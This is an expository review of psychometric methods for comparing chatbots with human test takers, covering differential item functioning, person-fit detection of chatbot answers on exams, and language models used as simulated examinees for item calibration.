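In stratum k, A people were right and B were wrong, C chatbots were right and D were wrong, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means no DIF, a ratio above 1 means the item favors people over equally able chatbots, and a ratio below 1 means it favors chatbots. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organization, conventionally treats a ratio of at least 2 or at most 0.5 as large, and one between about 0.67 and 1.5 as negligible. A ratio of 4 is therefore very large and, if the Rasch model holds, means the item is ln 4, or 1.39 logits, harder for chatbots.

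Logistic regression does the same job with an equation:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 g + \beta_3 R g$$

P is the chance of a right answer, R is the rest score, and g is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the group makes no difference once the rest score is known. If β₂ differs from zero but β₃ does not, the item shows uniform DIF, which means that one group has the same advantage, in logits, at every level of ability.

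The last term lets the advantage change with ability. With β₀ = −3, β₁ = 0.3, β₂ = 1 and β₃ = −0.1, chatbots with a rest score of 5 have a 27 percent chance of answering correctly, and people have an 18 percent chance. At a rest score of 15, chatbots have a 73 percent chance and people have an 82 percent chance. Mantel-Haenszel can miss such an item because the two advantages cancel when it pools the strata.

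### Six chatbots on two tests

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high school students took to prepare for their final exams. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which over 4,800 people took. Both tests included figures and formulas.

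The chatbots were an older and a newer version from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 3 Pro from Google, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 from Anthropic. The researchers uploaded each test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. They did this 20 times per chatbot, each time in a new session, which gave 120 "artificial students". They then reduced the larger group in each dataset until there were ten people for every chatbot run, and removed people whose rest scores no chatbot had matched.

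Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged an item under Mantel-Haenszel if the result was statistically significant and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. Under logistic regression, the result had to be significant and come with a gain of at least 0.035 in McFadden's R², a measure of how much the group terms improve the prediction. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

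### A sign that is probably reversed

Mantel-Haenszel also flagged all 20 of the items that logistic regression flagged, but in the opposite direction every time. If the directions were unrelated, this would happen about once in a million. The chemistry results show which method has the direction right:

| Chemistry item | Students right | Chatbots right | Favored group, logistic regression | Favored group, Mantel-Haenszel as published |
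|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots | Students |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots | Students |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Chatbots | Students |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Chatbots | Students |
| 5 | 92.1% | 80.2% | Students | Chatbots |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students | Chatbots |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Students | Chatbots |
| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students | Chatbots |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Students | Chatbots |
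| 22 | 65.8% | 24.0% | Students | Chatbots |

The other seven items that Mantel-Haenszel flagged in chemistry follow the same pattern. The method shows chatbots at an advantage on exactly the eight items where they scored lower than students, and at a disadvantage on nine items where they scored higher. Matching on ability can reverse a raw difference when one group is much more able, but these two groups had similar averages over all 22 items, with students getting 71 percent right and chatbots 76 percent. Matching them should not turn a 44-point deficit on item 6 into an advantage, let alone reverse the direction of the difference on all 17 items.

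The most likely explanation is that someone mixed up the groups. The analysis used a function in the statistical language R, and according to R Documentation's *Mantel-Haenszel DIF method*, the analyst must specify which group is focal (here, the chatbots). Naming the people instead would invert every odds ratio. Zeinfeld and colleagues have published their code, so someone could check. Such mistakes are easy to make. The manual for *difmh*, a command for the same test in the statistics package Stata, gives a formula in which a ratio above 1 favors the reference group, but its text says that such a ratio favors the focal group.

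Zeinfeld and colleagues instead treat the conflict as a disagreement between the methods. They also call it a key observation that DIF can favor chatbots on items where the chatbots' average is lower, and their examples, items 6 and 7, come from the Mantel-Haenszel list. Once the sign is corrected, the chemistry data no longer support that observation. But the two methods then agree on the direction of all 20 items, so the directions from logistic regression are better supported than Zeinfeld and colleagues suggest.

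### What the placebo runs tested

Zeinfeld and colleagues ran Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression on 50 placebo datasets per test to find out which method to trust. In each dataset, they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people, so any flagged item was a false alarm. They conclude that Mantel-Haenszel is too noisy to use alone and that logistic regression is far more stable.

Their counts don't really support this. Mantel-Haenszel produced 67 false alarms in 2,000 checks on the entrance exam (3.4 percent) and 28 in 1,100 on the chemistry test (2.5 percent). Both rates are below the roughly 5 percent expected from a significance test at the 5 percent level. Logistic regression produced none on the entrance exam but at least 31 on the chemistry test, slightly more than Mantel-Haenszel. False alarms at these rates would account for only one or two of the 29 flagged entrance-exam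 items.

Mantel-Haenszel flags more items than logistic regression mainly because its threshold is lower. If 70 percent of people get an item right and the dataset has ten people per chatbot run, a chatbot success rate of 61 percent reaches the Mantel-Haenszel threshold, an odds ratio of 1.5. To reach the logistic regression threshold, the chatbots' rate would have to fall to about 34 percent or rise to about 97 percent.

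About four fifths of the false alarms from logistic regression came from chemistry items 5, 9 and 10, each of which it flagged in at least eight of the 50 runs. Over 90 percent of students got these items right, and their item-total correlations were only 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend logistic regression only for items whose item-total correlation among people is at least 0.20, a common minimum for an acceptable item. This filter is sensible, though three items are not much evidence for where to put the cutoff. The filter removes item 5 from the table above.

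Neither method flagged chemistry item 20, which has one of the largest gaps in the test. Every chatbot run got it right, but only 55 percent of students did. The item may have been missed because the estimated odds ratio is zero when chatbots give no wrong answers, and software can have trouble with such estimates. Anyone using the method to find items that chatbots solve easily would want to check for this.

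A more serious limitation of the placebo runs is that each placebo group consisted of 60 different people, whereas the chatbot group consisted of six programs answering the same items repeatedly. To imitate that, a placebo would need six ordinary students who each hand in 20 copies of the same answer sheet. On an item that 70 percent of people get right, such a group can only have a success rate of 0, 17, 33, 50, 67, 83 or 100 percent. Only 67 percent is close enough to 70 to escape a Mantel-Haenszel flag, and the chance that exactly four of the six students are right is 32 percent. The method would therefore flag about two thirds of such items even though the students are ordinary. Logistic regression would flag about a fifth.

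Mantel-Haenszel actually flagged 77 percent of the items in chemistry and 73 percent in the entrance exam, while logistic regression flagged 45 and 25 percent. The calculation exaggerates the problem because it ignores the matching and assumes that a chatbot never changes its answer. But many of the flags, especially on the entrance exam, could reflect peculiarities of these six chatbots. The differences would still be real for those six, but another six might differ from people on other items.

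*LLMs as Math Examinees*, a conference paper from April 2026, proposes a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis of 300 language models on the TIMSS mathematics items. Even if many of the models are closely related, that would be a much better sample.

### What the flagged items have in common

Two chemistry education experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. One of them leads the national team that analyzes the chemistry matriculation exams each year. The two experts worked separately, then discussed each item until they agreed.

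In their account, the items that favored chatbots require applying a formal rule or trap students who have a common misconception. Item 12 catches students who think that table salt consists of atoms, not ions. Item 17 requires applying conservation of mass to the whole system in which a metal reacts, not just to the metal. Item 19 asks for oxidation states, which follow from a fixed procedure, and item 16 requires tracking the concentration of a solution through several steps.

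Of the items that favored students, 6 and 7 use diagrams with unstated conventions, such as leaving out solvent molecules. Items 14 and 15 depend on careful reading and long calculations. Item 15 includes the statement that "the volumes were measured under the same conditions", which implies that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Item 14 requires converting a volume of gas to moles, then to moles of another substance, and finally to a mass.

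This is plausible, and the trouble with diagrams fits what happened with the TIMSS number line. But the experts knew beforehand which group each item favored and, as Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge, did not look at any unflagged items, many of which may also have diagrams or long calculations. Item 16 also counts a little against the explanation for calculations, because it requires several steps and the chatbots did very well on it. Asking for only a list of final answers may have made long calculations harder for the older chatbots, which don't work through a problem unless they write out the steps.

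The experts' account does not cover item 22, where the chatbots did worst. If half the runs came from the newer chatbots, those got it right at most 48 percent of the time, so it was hard for them too. The 48 percent success rate on item 6, by contrast, could mean that the newer chatbots nearly always read the diagram correctly and the older ones almost never did, but an average over all six chatbots is not enough to tell. Separate results for each chatbot would be useful, since a weakness that only the older versions have is mostly of historical interest by now.

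### Matching when most items differ

The chatbots' scores have two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that this may impair the matching, because few chatbots have scores in between. They repeated the analysis with only the older versions. They also warn that the newer versions may have been trained on the items. An item whose answer a chatbot has memorized would appear to favor chatbots, whatever the item tests.

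The matching also depends on the other items being mostly fair to both groups, which is doubtful when 17 of 22 show DIF. For example, suppose a test has ten text items and ten diagram items, and people do equally well on both. A person with 12 right answers has about six of each kind, while a chatbot with the same total might have nine text items and three diagram items. An analyst who matches them on the total will find that text items favor chatbots (90 to 60 percent) and diagram items favor people (60 to 30 percent).

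If the analyst matches on the text items alone, the chatbot is compared with people who also got nine of those right, and who got about nine of the diagram items right too. The text items then show no DIF, and the diagram items favor people by 90 to 30 percent. If the analyst matches on the diagram items instead, those show no DIF, and the text items favor chatbots by 90 to 30 percent. All three analyses use the same answers, and nothing in the answers shows which analysis is right. This is the linking problem from the comparison of separate calibrations, and it arises here because the rest score serves as the link.

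When two groups have equal totals, an advantage on some items has to come with a disadvantage on others, so the flagged items tend to split fairly evenly. Here they split 8 to 9 and 15 to 14 under Mantel-Haenszel, and 4 to 6 and 6 to 4 under logistic regression. These splits are not evidence that chatbots have about as many strengths as weaknesses relative to people. It is safer to conclude that chatbots do better, compared with students, on the rule-based items than on the diagram items.

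R Documentation describes two remedies. Purification removes the flagged items from the matching score and repeats the analysis until the list of flagged items stops changing. Alternatively, the analyst can choose anchor items in advance. Zeinfeld and colleagues used neither. Purification works best when only a few items work differently for the two groups, and in chemistry the first round would leave only five items for matching, all selected by a doubtful standard of fairness. To use anchors, the analyst needs an independent reason to believe that they work the same way for both groups, and nobody has yet offered a convincing one for people and chatbots.

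A third option is to give up the single scale. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) compares people with question-answering systems using an item response model in which each respondent has several abilities, and argues that a single ranking of skill and difficulty is too limiting. In the invented test, separate abilities for text and diagrams would remove the DIF, because the chatbot would be strong in one and weak in the other. This seems a more natural description when the flagged items share an obvious feature, but it requires the items within each group to be invariant, and 22 items would hardly be enough to check that.

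### Recognizing a chatbot by its answers

DIF analysis examines the table of answers column by column to find unusual items. Person-fit statistics are calculated for each row instead, and identify respondents whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unusual. Examiners use these statistics to find people who guessed or copied.

One of the simplest person-fit statistics is the number of Guttman errors, G. The analyst puts the items in order from easiest to hardest for the whole group, then counts the pairs in which a respondent missed the easier item and got the harder one right. These four respondents all got three of five items right:

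| Answers, from easiest to hardest item | G |
|---|---|
| 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 | 3 |
| 0 0 1 1 1 | 6 |

With r right answers out of J items, the maximum value of G is r(J − r), which is 6 here. Dividing G by this maximum gives G*, which runs from 0 to 1 and makes it easier to compare respondents with different totals. Neither statistic requires fitting an item response model.

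Sorenson and Hanson (2024) were the first to look for chatbots this way, in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*. They compared ChatGPT with students on 20 university exams, using the Rasch model and its outfit statistic, which grows when a respondent gives answers that are very unlikely under the model. ChatGPT did not stand out at first, but it became an obvious outlier when they fixed the ability scale using only questions that most students answered correctly, then refitted the rest.

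Florida State University, where Hanson works, reports that ChatGPT sometimes missed every easier question and got every hard one right. If a scale is based on easy questions, such a respondent appears to have very low ability, so its success on the hard questions is very unexpected.

Sorenson and Hanson set the threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT run, so the university's description of the accuracy as almost 100 percent is true of the share of runs caught. At that threshold, the method also flagged fewer than 10 percent of honest students on most of the exams. In a class of 200 where ten students used ChatGPT, a false-alarm rate close to 10 percent would mean accusing up to 19 honest students along with the ten. The evidence also came from a single chatbot, the now very old ChatGPT 3.5.

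Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, tried four person-fit statistics, including G and G*, on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the same chemistry test as the later DIF study and 20 quantitative entrance-exam items. They ran each chatbot 20 times and mixed the runs of one chatbot at a time with the answers of 380 people.

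The chatbots had significantly more unusual patterns than people in all 24 comparisons. The p-values are too small because the tests counted 20 runs of one program as 20 independent respondents, but the separation is clear. The test statistics imply that a random chatbot run had a more unusual pattern than a random student roughly 95 percent of the time or more in chemistry, and 80 to 90 percent of the time on the entrance exam. This shows that the groups differ, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone. Strugatski and Alexandron also note that a learning disability can produce an unusual pattern.

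The chatbots also differed from one another. In chemistry, GPT-4o stood out from the other two on some statistics, and on the entrance exam the clearest difference was between Claude and Gemini. These differences are another reason to be careful about pooling six chatbots into one group for a DIF analysis.

The method works less well as more respondents use chatbots. When the researchers kept the 20 chatbot runs but reduced the number of people to 180, most differences remained. With only 60 people, chatbots made up a quarter of the group, and most differences were no longer significant. This is mainly because the chatbots' answers help determine which items count as easy, so their patterns start to look normal. The smaller sample explains little of the change. An exam board could presumably avoid the problem by taking the order of difficulty from an earlier, supervised group.

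### What detection implies about invariance

If measurement invariance held, this kind of detection would fail. Under the Rasch model, respondents with the same total score have the same chance of producing any given pattern of answers, whatever their ability. With invariant items, this would also be true of a person and a chatbot with equal totals, so no statistic based only on the pattern could distinguish them. The success of person-fit statistics is therefore evidence against invariance on these tests, even though the researchers were looking for cheating. Researchers can also use these statistics to show that the patterns differ without identifying which items are responsible, which avoids some of the difficulty with anchors.

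Sühr and colleagues propose rejecting strong invariance between people and language models when their item parameters differ significantly. Many comparisons between human groups would also fail that test. In an example from Stata's manual, four of nine mathematics and science items show significant DIF between male and female students, but the differences are small, with the largest odds ratio at 1.6. In the chemistry data, the raw odds of a right answer are 12 times higher for students than for chatbots on item 6, and about 50 times higher for chatbots than for students on item 17. These ratios are not matched on ability, but the groups' average scores are so close that matching is unlikely to change them much.

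These differences are large enough that a chatbot's place on a human scale depends heavily on which items are used. These chatbots would score far below the average student on a chemistry test made of items like 6, 14 and 15, and far above on one made of items like 16, 17 and 19. The order of item difficulty is also almost unrelated between the two groups, with a rank correlation of about 0.05 between their success rates on the 22 items.

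This also limits a practical use of joint analysis. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that language models' answers could help calibrate items when human answers are scarce, if both groups can be put on a defensible common scale. It lists DIF among the things researchers would have to check first. On the chemistry test, adding the chatbots' answers would have worsened the estimates of how difficult the items were for people.

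Better chatbots will be harder to detect this way, even if the items still work differently for them than for people, because near-perfect scores leave little room for an unusual pattern of answers. A respondent who gets all 22 items right has no Guttman errors. One who misses a single item can have at most 21, and one who misses half can have at most 121.

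## Models used as simulated test takers

Piloting new items on people is slow and expensive for exam boards, and anyone who sees an item might leak it. Researchers hope to replace some or all of these people with simulated test takers, which are language models that answer as people would.

To replace a pilot, a simulated group has to match the level and spread of human ability, including the lower tail, as well as rank the items correctly by difficulty. The board also uses a pilot to estimate how many students will get each item right, to find items that fail to separate strong students from weak ones, and to check that the test has enough easy items for the weakest.

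Suppose that the abilities of the people in a pilot follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that every simulated test taker has an ability of exactly 1. Under the Rasch model, three items would have these success rates:

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Simulated test takers | 88% | 73% | 50% |

The order is perfect, but the board would think the test is much easier than it is. It would also conclude that no item separates strong respondents from weak ones, because among equally able respondents, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another.

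### Repeated runs of one model

The simplest way to get a group of respondents is to ask one model many times. In *The answer may vary*, Buhl (2025) gave each of five models 60 multiple-choice anesthesiology items 100 times and compared their results with those of clinical fellows, who are doctors in specialist training. The fellows averaged 57 percent correct, and the models averaged between 58 and 85 percent. For three models, the proportion correct on each item correlated with the fellows' at 0.28 or 0.29. The two highest-scoring models showed no correlation, and no model's results predicted the items' correlations with the total score.

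That last failure was almost inevitable, because a hundred runs of one model differ only by chance, like the equally able respondents in the table above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 gave consistent answers from run to run, so each must have got most items right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which leaves little variation for ranking 60 items. The study is good evidence against using repeated runs as a pilot sample, but not much evidence about more varied groups.

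### Mixtures of models

Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (*Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, 2024) ran six models 150 times each on 20 questions from one lesson of a college algebra textbook. At least 99 American students had answered each question. The researchers first scored the models on the scale calibrated with students, then estimated the questions' difficulties again from each model's runs alone. The last column below gives the typical (root mean square) error of those estimates in logits.

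| | Average ability | Standard deviation | Rank correlation with human difficulty | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | | |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 4.03 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 2.67 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | −0.07 | 1.37 |

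Each model's abilities varied only about a third to three fifths as much as the students' did. GPT-3.5 ranked the items by difficulty almost as well as a sample of 50 students did (0.89), although those 50 were also part of the group used as the standard. But its typical error was 1.90 logits, compared with 0.55 for the 50 students. The human difficulties run from about −2 to 2. If they are evenly spread, assigning all 20 items the average difficulty would produce an error of about 1.2, smaller than any model's.

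Combining models widens the spread of ability. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the table, an equal mixture of all six would have a standard deviation of 0.84, close to the students' 0.98. Without Llama 2, it would fall to 0.55. So most of the mixture's weak test takers come from Llama 2, the one model whose item difficulties are unrelated to the students'. Such a group can have about the same distribution of ability as the students while its weak members miss different items than weak students do.

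Liu and colleagues chose their mixture more carefully. They matched each of 50 students with the simulated respondent whose answers were most similar, then drew new simulated respondents from the models in the same proportions as the matches. A group of 100 of these reached a rank correlation of 0.86 and a typical error of 1.78, which was no real improvement on GPT-3.5 alone. Adding 50 of them to the 50 students raised the students' rank correlation from 0.89 to 0.93, but with 20 items that gain could easily be chance. It also increased the error from 0.55 to 0.71.

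### The psychometric alignment metric, and personas

*Psychometric Alignment* (He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed Pearson's correlation between the Rasch difficulties from people and from models as a standard measure for simulated groups. Laverghetta and colleagues had used the same statistic in 2021.

They argue for it by showing that total scores can match even when item difficulties don't. They took real students' answers to a mathematics test and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the items. Every student's total stayed the same, but the correlation between the item difficulties before and after shuffling was only 0.07.

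He-Yueya and colleagues also tested the metric on artificial data with 50 items and two groups of 200. It averaged 0.95 when all the items worked the same way in both groups, 0.81 when 10 had different difficulties, and 0.37 when all 50 did. It stayed at 0.95 when one group was a logit weaker and less varied in ability than the other. They count this as robustness, which is fair if the aim is to check whether items work alike in both groups. But it is a limitation when deciding whether models can replace a pilot, because a group with the wrong level and spread of ability can still get a nearly perfect score.

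They applied the metric to three sets of 50 items:

- mathematics questions from Eedi, an online learning platform, answered mostly by 11- and 12-year-olds in England
- English words from WordBank, a database of parents' reports on which words their toddlers can say
- Spanish words from the language app Duolingo, answered by English speakers.

A mixture of ten open models, tested only on the mathematics items, did not come close to matching the students. The researchers then gave five models earlier questions and answers, along with personas based on real people's details, such as an 11-year-old girl eligible for free school meals. Some prompts also asked the model to consider whether such a person could solve the problem, and to give a plausible wrong answer if not. The table shows the result of each model's best prompt.

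| | Mathematics | First-language vocabulary | Spanish vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other samples of people | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Llama 70B | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Random answers | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.07 |

Personas do clearly better than random answers but much worse than other people. He-Yueya and colleagues also observe that smaller models tend to do better. The evidence for this is weak, since Llama 70B was the best model on first-language vocabulary and GPT-4 had only one prompt per dataset. With 50 items, the 95 percent interval around a correlation of 0.58 runs from 0.36 to 0.74, so chance could explain many of the differences between models.

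Fine-tuning three small models on other people's answers to other items did not improve on the best persona prompts in mathematics or Spanish. It did help with first-language vocabulary, where the best fine-tuned model was about as useful as answers from 10 to 20 real children. Reporting success as an equivalent number of respondents is more useful than reporting a correlation, because a test designer can compare that number with the cost of recruiting people.

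### Ability levels and skill profiles

A prompt can also state the test taker's ability. Simple labels such as "weak student" barely changed accuracy in the models Li and colleagues tested. More detailed levels seem to work better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models play students at the four achievement levels of the American NAEP tests, in the same proportions as the real population. The resulting item difficulties correlated with the real ones at 0.75 to 0.82 in mathematics.

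That figure comes from the literature review in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, July 2026). The paper describes two failures of simulated groups. One is a biased level, usually because models trained to give correct answers do better than the population. The other is reduced variability, where the simulated respondents cluster in a narrow band even when a prompt changes their answers. If the human difficulty of a few items is known, a designer can correct a biased level afterwards by adding a constant to every difficulty, but this can't restore differences between items that every simulated respondent got right.

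Zhou and colleagues tried to fix both failures with cognitive diagnostic profiles, which describe the skills a student has and lacks. They used 15 fraction subtraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered, and divided the subject into five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number. A student has either mastered a skill or not, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible profiles. They prompted the model to act as an experienced teacher and predict the exact answers of a student with a given profile. A student who can't borrow will probably miss 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 but could still solve 6/7 − 4/7.

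They simulated 536 students with no profiles, with all 32 profiles equally likely, and with the profiles as common as they were among the real students. These are the results for four of their eight models, the first three with reasoning switched on:

| Model | Profiles | Average ability | Standard deviation | Rank correlation, proportion correct | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
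| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 26 |
| | Equally likely | −0.56 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 22 |
| | As among students | 0.08 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | None | 1.35 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 47 |
| | Equally likely | −0.48 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 20 |
| | As among students | 0.16 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | None | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 48 |
| | Equally likely | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 16 |
| | As among students | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 22 |
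| Qwen 3.5 27B | None | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 39 |
| | Equally likely | −0.62 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 38 |
| | As among students | −0.39 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 34 |

The two Gemini models came very close to the students once given realistic profiles. Qwen 3.5 27B couldn't simulate strong students, whereas a model that is too capable can't reproduce students' mistakes. Even when told that a student had mastered all five skills, Qwen answered at only about the average student's level.

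Zhou and colleagues report even larger gains for Rasch difficulty, but the figures without profiles mean little. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, adding profiles raised the rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.90 and reduced the typical error from 6.31 to 0.90 logits. Without profiles, the model's 536 runs produced only three different patterns of right and wrong answers, so many items had no finite difficulty and their estimates depended on where the software stopped. Rasch difficulty and proportion correct have to order the items identically when every run answers every item. The two measures agree with profiles, but without them the rank correlation is 0.24 for Rasch difficulty and 0.33 for proportion correct, which is a sign of the estimation problem.

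The baseline is also weak by design. The model is prompted for the answers of "a typical student", so repeating the prompt 536 times should produce a narrow spread. Gemini 3.1 Pro put the items in nearly the right order even without profiles. The profiles mainly gave it a better level and more varied answers.

Without profiles, the model's runs produced only five answer patterns, and 64 percent of the runs got every item right, even though the standard deviation of 0.96 looks almost perfect. With realistic profiles, the runs produced 56 patterns, compared with 267 among the students.

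It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the language model. A few lines of code could mark an item wrong whenever the profile lacks a skill that the item needs. If the profiles were equally likely, half of the simulated students would solve an item that needs one skill and a quarter would solve an item that needs two. That alone would rank the items by the number of skills they require, and Zhou and colleagues did not compare the language model with such a rule. The realistic profile frequencies came from the same 536 students whose results the simulation had to match, so this condition is an upper bound, as the researchers acknowledge. The items have also been public for many years. A trial on unpublished items, with frequencies from an earlier class, would be much more convincing. It would be cheap to run, since 100 simulated students cost about $4 with Gemini 3.0 Flash and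 $14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Training a model to answer at set ability levels

An exam board that has many past answers from test takers can train a model on them. Maeda (2024), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, fine-tuned transformers to answer English grammar items as the two-parameter model predicts people of a given ability would. Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, extended the idea to Qwen3, a family of open generative models.

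Ormerod divided the ability scale into 20 bands, most of them 0.3 logits wide, and gave each a label, from "Critical" to "Exemplary". A statistical model fitted to real students' answers gave the probability that a student in each band would choose each option on each training item. Ormerod then fine-tuned Qwen3 so that, given an item and a band's label, its probabilities for the options were close to those estimated for students in that band.

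To estimate the parameters of a new item, one asks the model for its probabilities under all 20 labels and fits a curve through the 20 chances of a right answer:

$$(a,b) = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_k w_k \left(P_k - \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\bar\theta_k-b)}}\right)^2$$

Here P_k is the model's probability for the right option under label k, θ̄_k is the average ability in that band, and w_k is the share of students in it. Because the labels set the spread of ability, the simulated students can only all respond alike if the model's probabilities don't change with the label.

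Ormerod tested this on 275 sixth-grade English items with 754,000 student answers, and on the 667 medical licensing items that Li and colleagues also used. In *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, Ormerod and Kim (2026) repeated the test with the newer Qwen3.5, using 4,848 mathematics items, some with pictures, and 13.9 million answers. They also added a guessing parameter. All correlations below are for items the model had not seen in training.

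| Items and method | Difficulty | Discrimination | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: Qwen3 14B, simulated students | 0.50 | 0.45 | |
| English: ModernBERT, direct prediction | 0.24 | 0.06 | |
| Medicine: Qwen3 8B, simulated students | 0.38 | | |
| Mathematics: Qwen3.5 9B, simulated students | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Mathematics: MetaMath, direct prediction | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics: MathBERT, direct prediction | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

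On medical items, the best Qwen3 model's typical error was 0.288, only slightly below the 0.31 that results from giving every item the same difficulty. The mathematics result is much stronger, and the 730 test items came from different templates than the training items, so the model couldn't succeed by recognizing near-copies.

The method is still weakest at estimating discrimination. Ormerod thought it particularly good at this, but in the larger study its estimates correlated slightly less well with the real values than direct predictions did. Ormerod and Kim think that dividing ability into bands may lose information about how steep the curves are.

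It is also uncertain whether imitating students is what improves predictions of difficulty. The methods that predict difficulty directly used older, text-only models, while Qwen3.5 could also see the pictures. A fairer comparison would train Qwen3.5 to predict difficulty directly. The mathematics prompt also includes the correct answer, so the model doesn't have to solve anything. Its task is closer to estimating how many students at each level will choose each option than to taking a test. This avoids the problem of models being too capable to make the mistakes students make, but it requires a large bank of human answers to similar items.

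### How good summary statistics can hide a bad match

The clearest example of a misleading simulation used a questionnaire rather than a reasoning test. *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (Song and Hong, 2026) used 14 self-report items on digital skills, seven about computers and seven about mobile devices. Respondents say whether they can do things such as scan for malware without help, on a four-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". The researchers calibrated the items on 6,245 Korean adults, then had the open model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 personas that matched the population in age, education, region and sex.

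| | Computers: people | Computers: personas | Mobile: people | Mobile: personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency (α) | 0.965 | 0.944 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Average on the human scale | 0.31 | 2.72 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Standard deviation | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Answers in the lowest category | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| Lowest category on every item | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

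Cronbach's α, a standard measure of how well a questionnaire's items hang together, looks excellent in every column. For k items it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\text{sum of item variances}}{\text{variance of total scores}}\right)$$

On the computer items, the sum of the personas' item variances was 45 percent of the human sum, and the variance of their total scores was 41 percent of the human variance. α depends on the ratio of these two quantities, which hardly changed, so α stayed high even though the simulated sample lacked people with the fewest skills.

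A fit statistic called infit did reveal a problem. It compares how far the answers stray from the fitted model's expectations with how far they should stray by chance:

$$\text{infit}_i = \frac{\sum_j (x_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{\sum_j V_{ij}}$$

Here x is respondent j's answer to item i, and E and V are its expected value and variance under the human-calibrated model. Infit should be about 1. For 12 of the 14 items, the personas' infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, so their answers were too predictable. The values for the other two items, both about malware, were 1.46 and 1.78, because the personas' answers made malware scanning appear much harder than people reported.

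A designer who trusted the personas would have wrongly merged the two lowest categories of the computer items, because hardly any personas used the lowest. Merging them in the human data would leave 26 percent of people at the very bottom of the scale, where the questionnaire can't tell them apart. The designer would also have added only harder items, when measuring people requires easier ones too.

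Song and Hong tried three preregistered remedies. Removing an instruction against stereotypes and reversing the order of the categories made almost no difference. Adding facts about each persona's technology access and use raised the share of lowest-category answers to only 1.3 percent. Even for those personas who had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category for only 17 percent of answers about computers, compared with 78 percent among real people who had not used it. The model mostly chose "not really" instead of "not at all".

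This result comes from one model and one questionnaire, and a model's tendency to avoid extreme categories may have no equivalent on a test with right answers. But the same check would also fail on a reasoning test, because α depends on the same two variances there.

### Which pilot decisions simulated answers can support

The mathematics model's typical error of 0.55 logits shows roughly how much a good simulation could improve a pilot's difficulty estimates. By the formula for the standard error of a difficulty, a pilot with about 15 students has a similar error if around 65 percent of them answer the item correctly. So if the prediction's errors are independent of the pilot's, combining the two is like adding 15 students to the pilot. That would reduce the error from 0.38 to 0.31 logits in a pilot of 30 students, but only from 0.121 to 0.118 in a pilot of 300.

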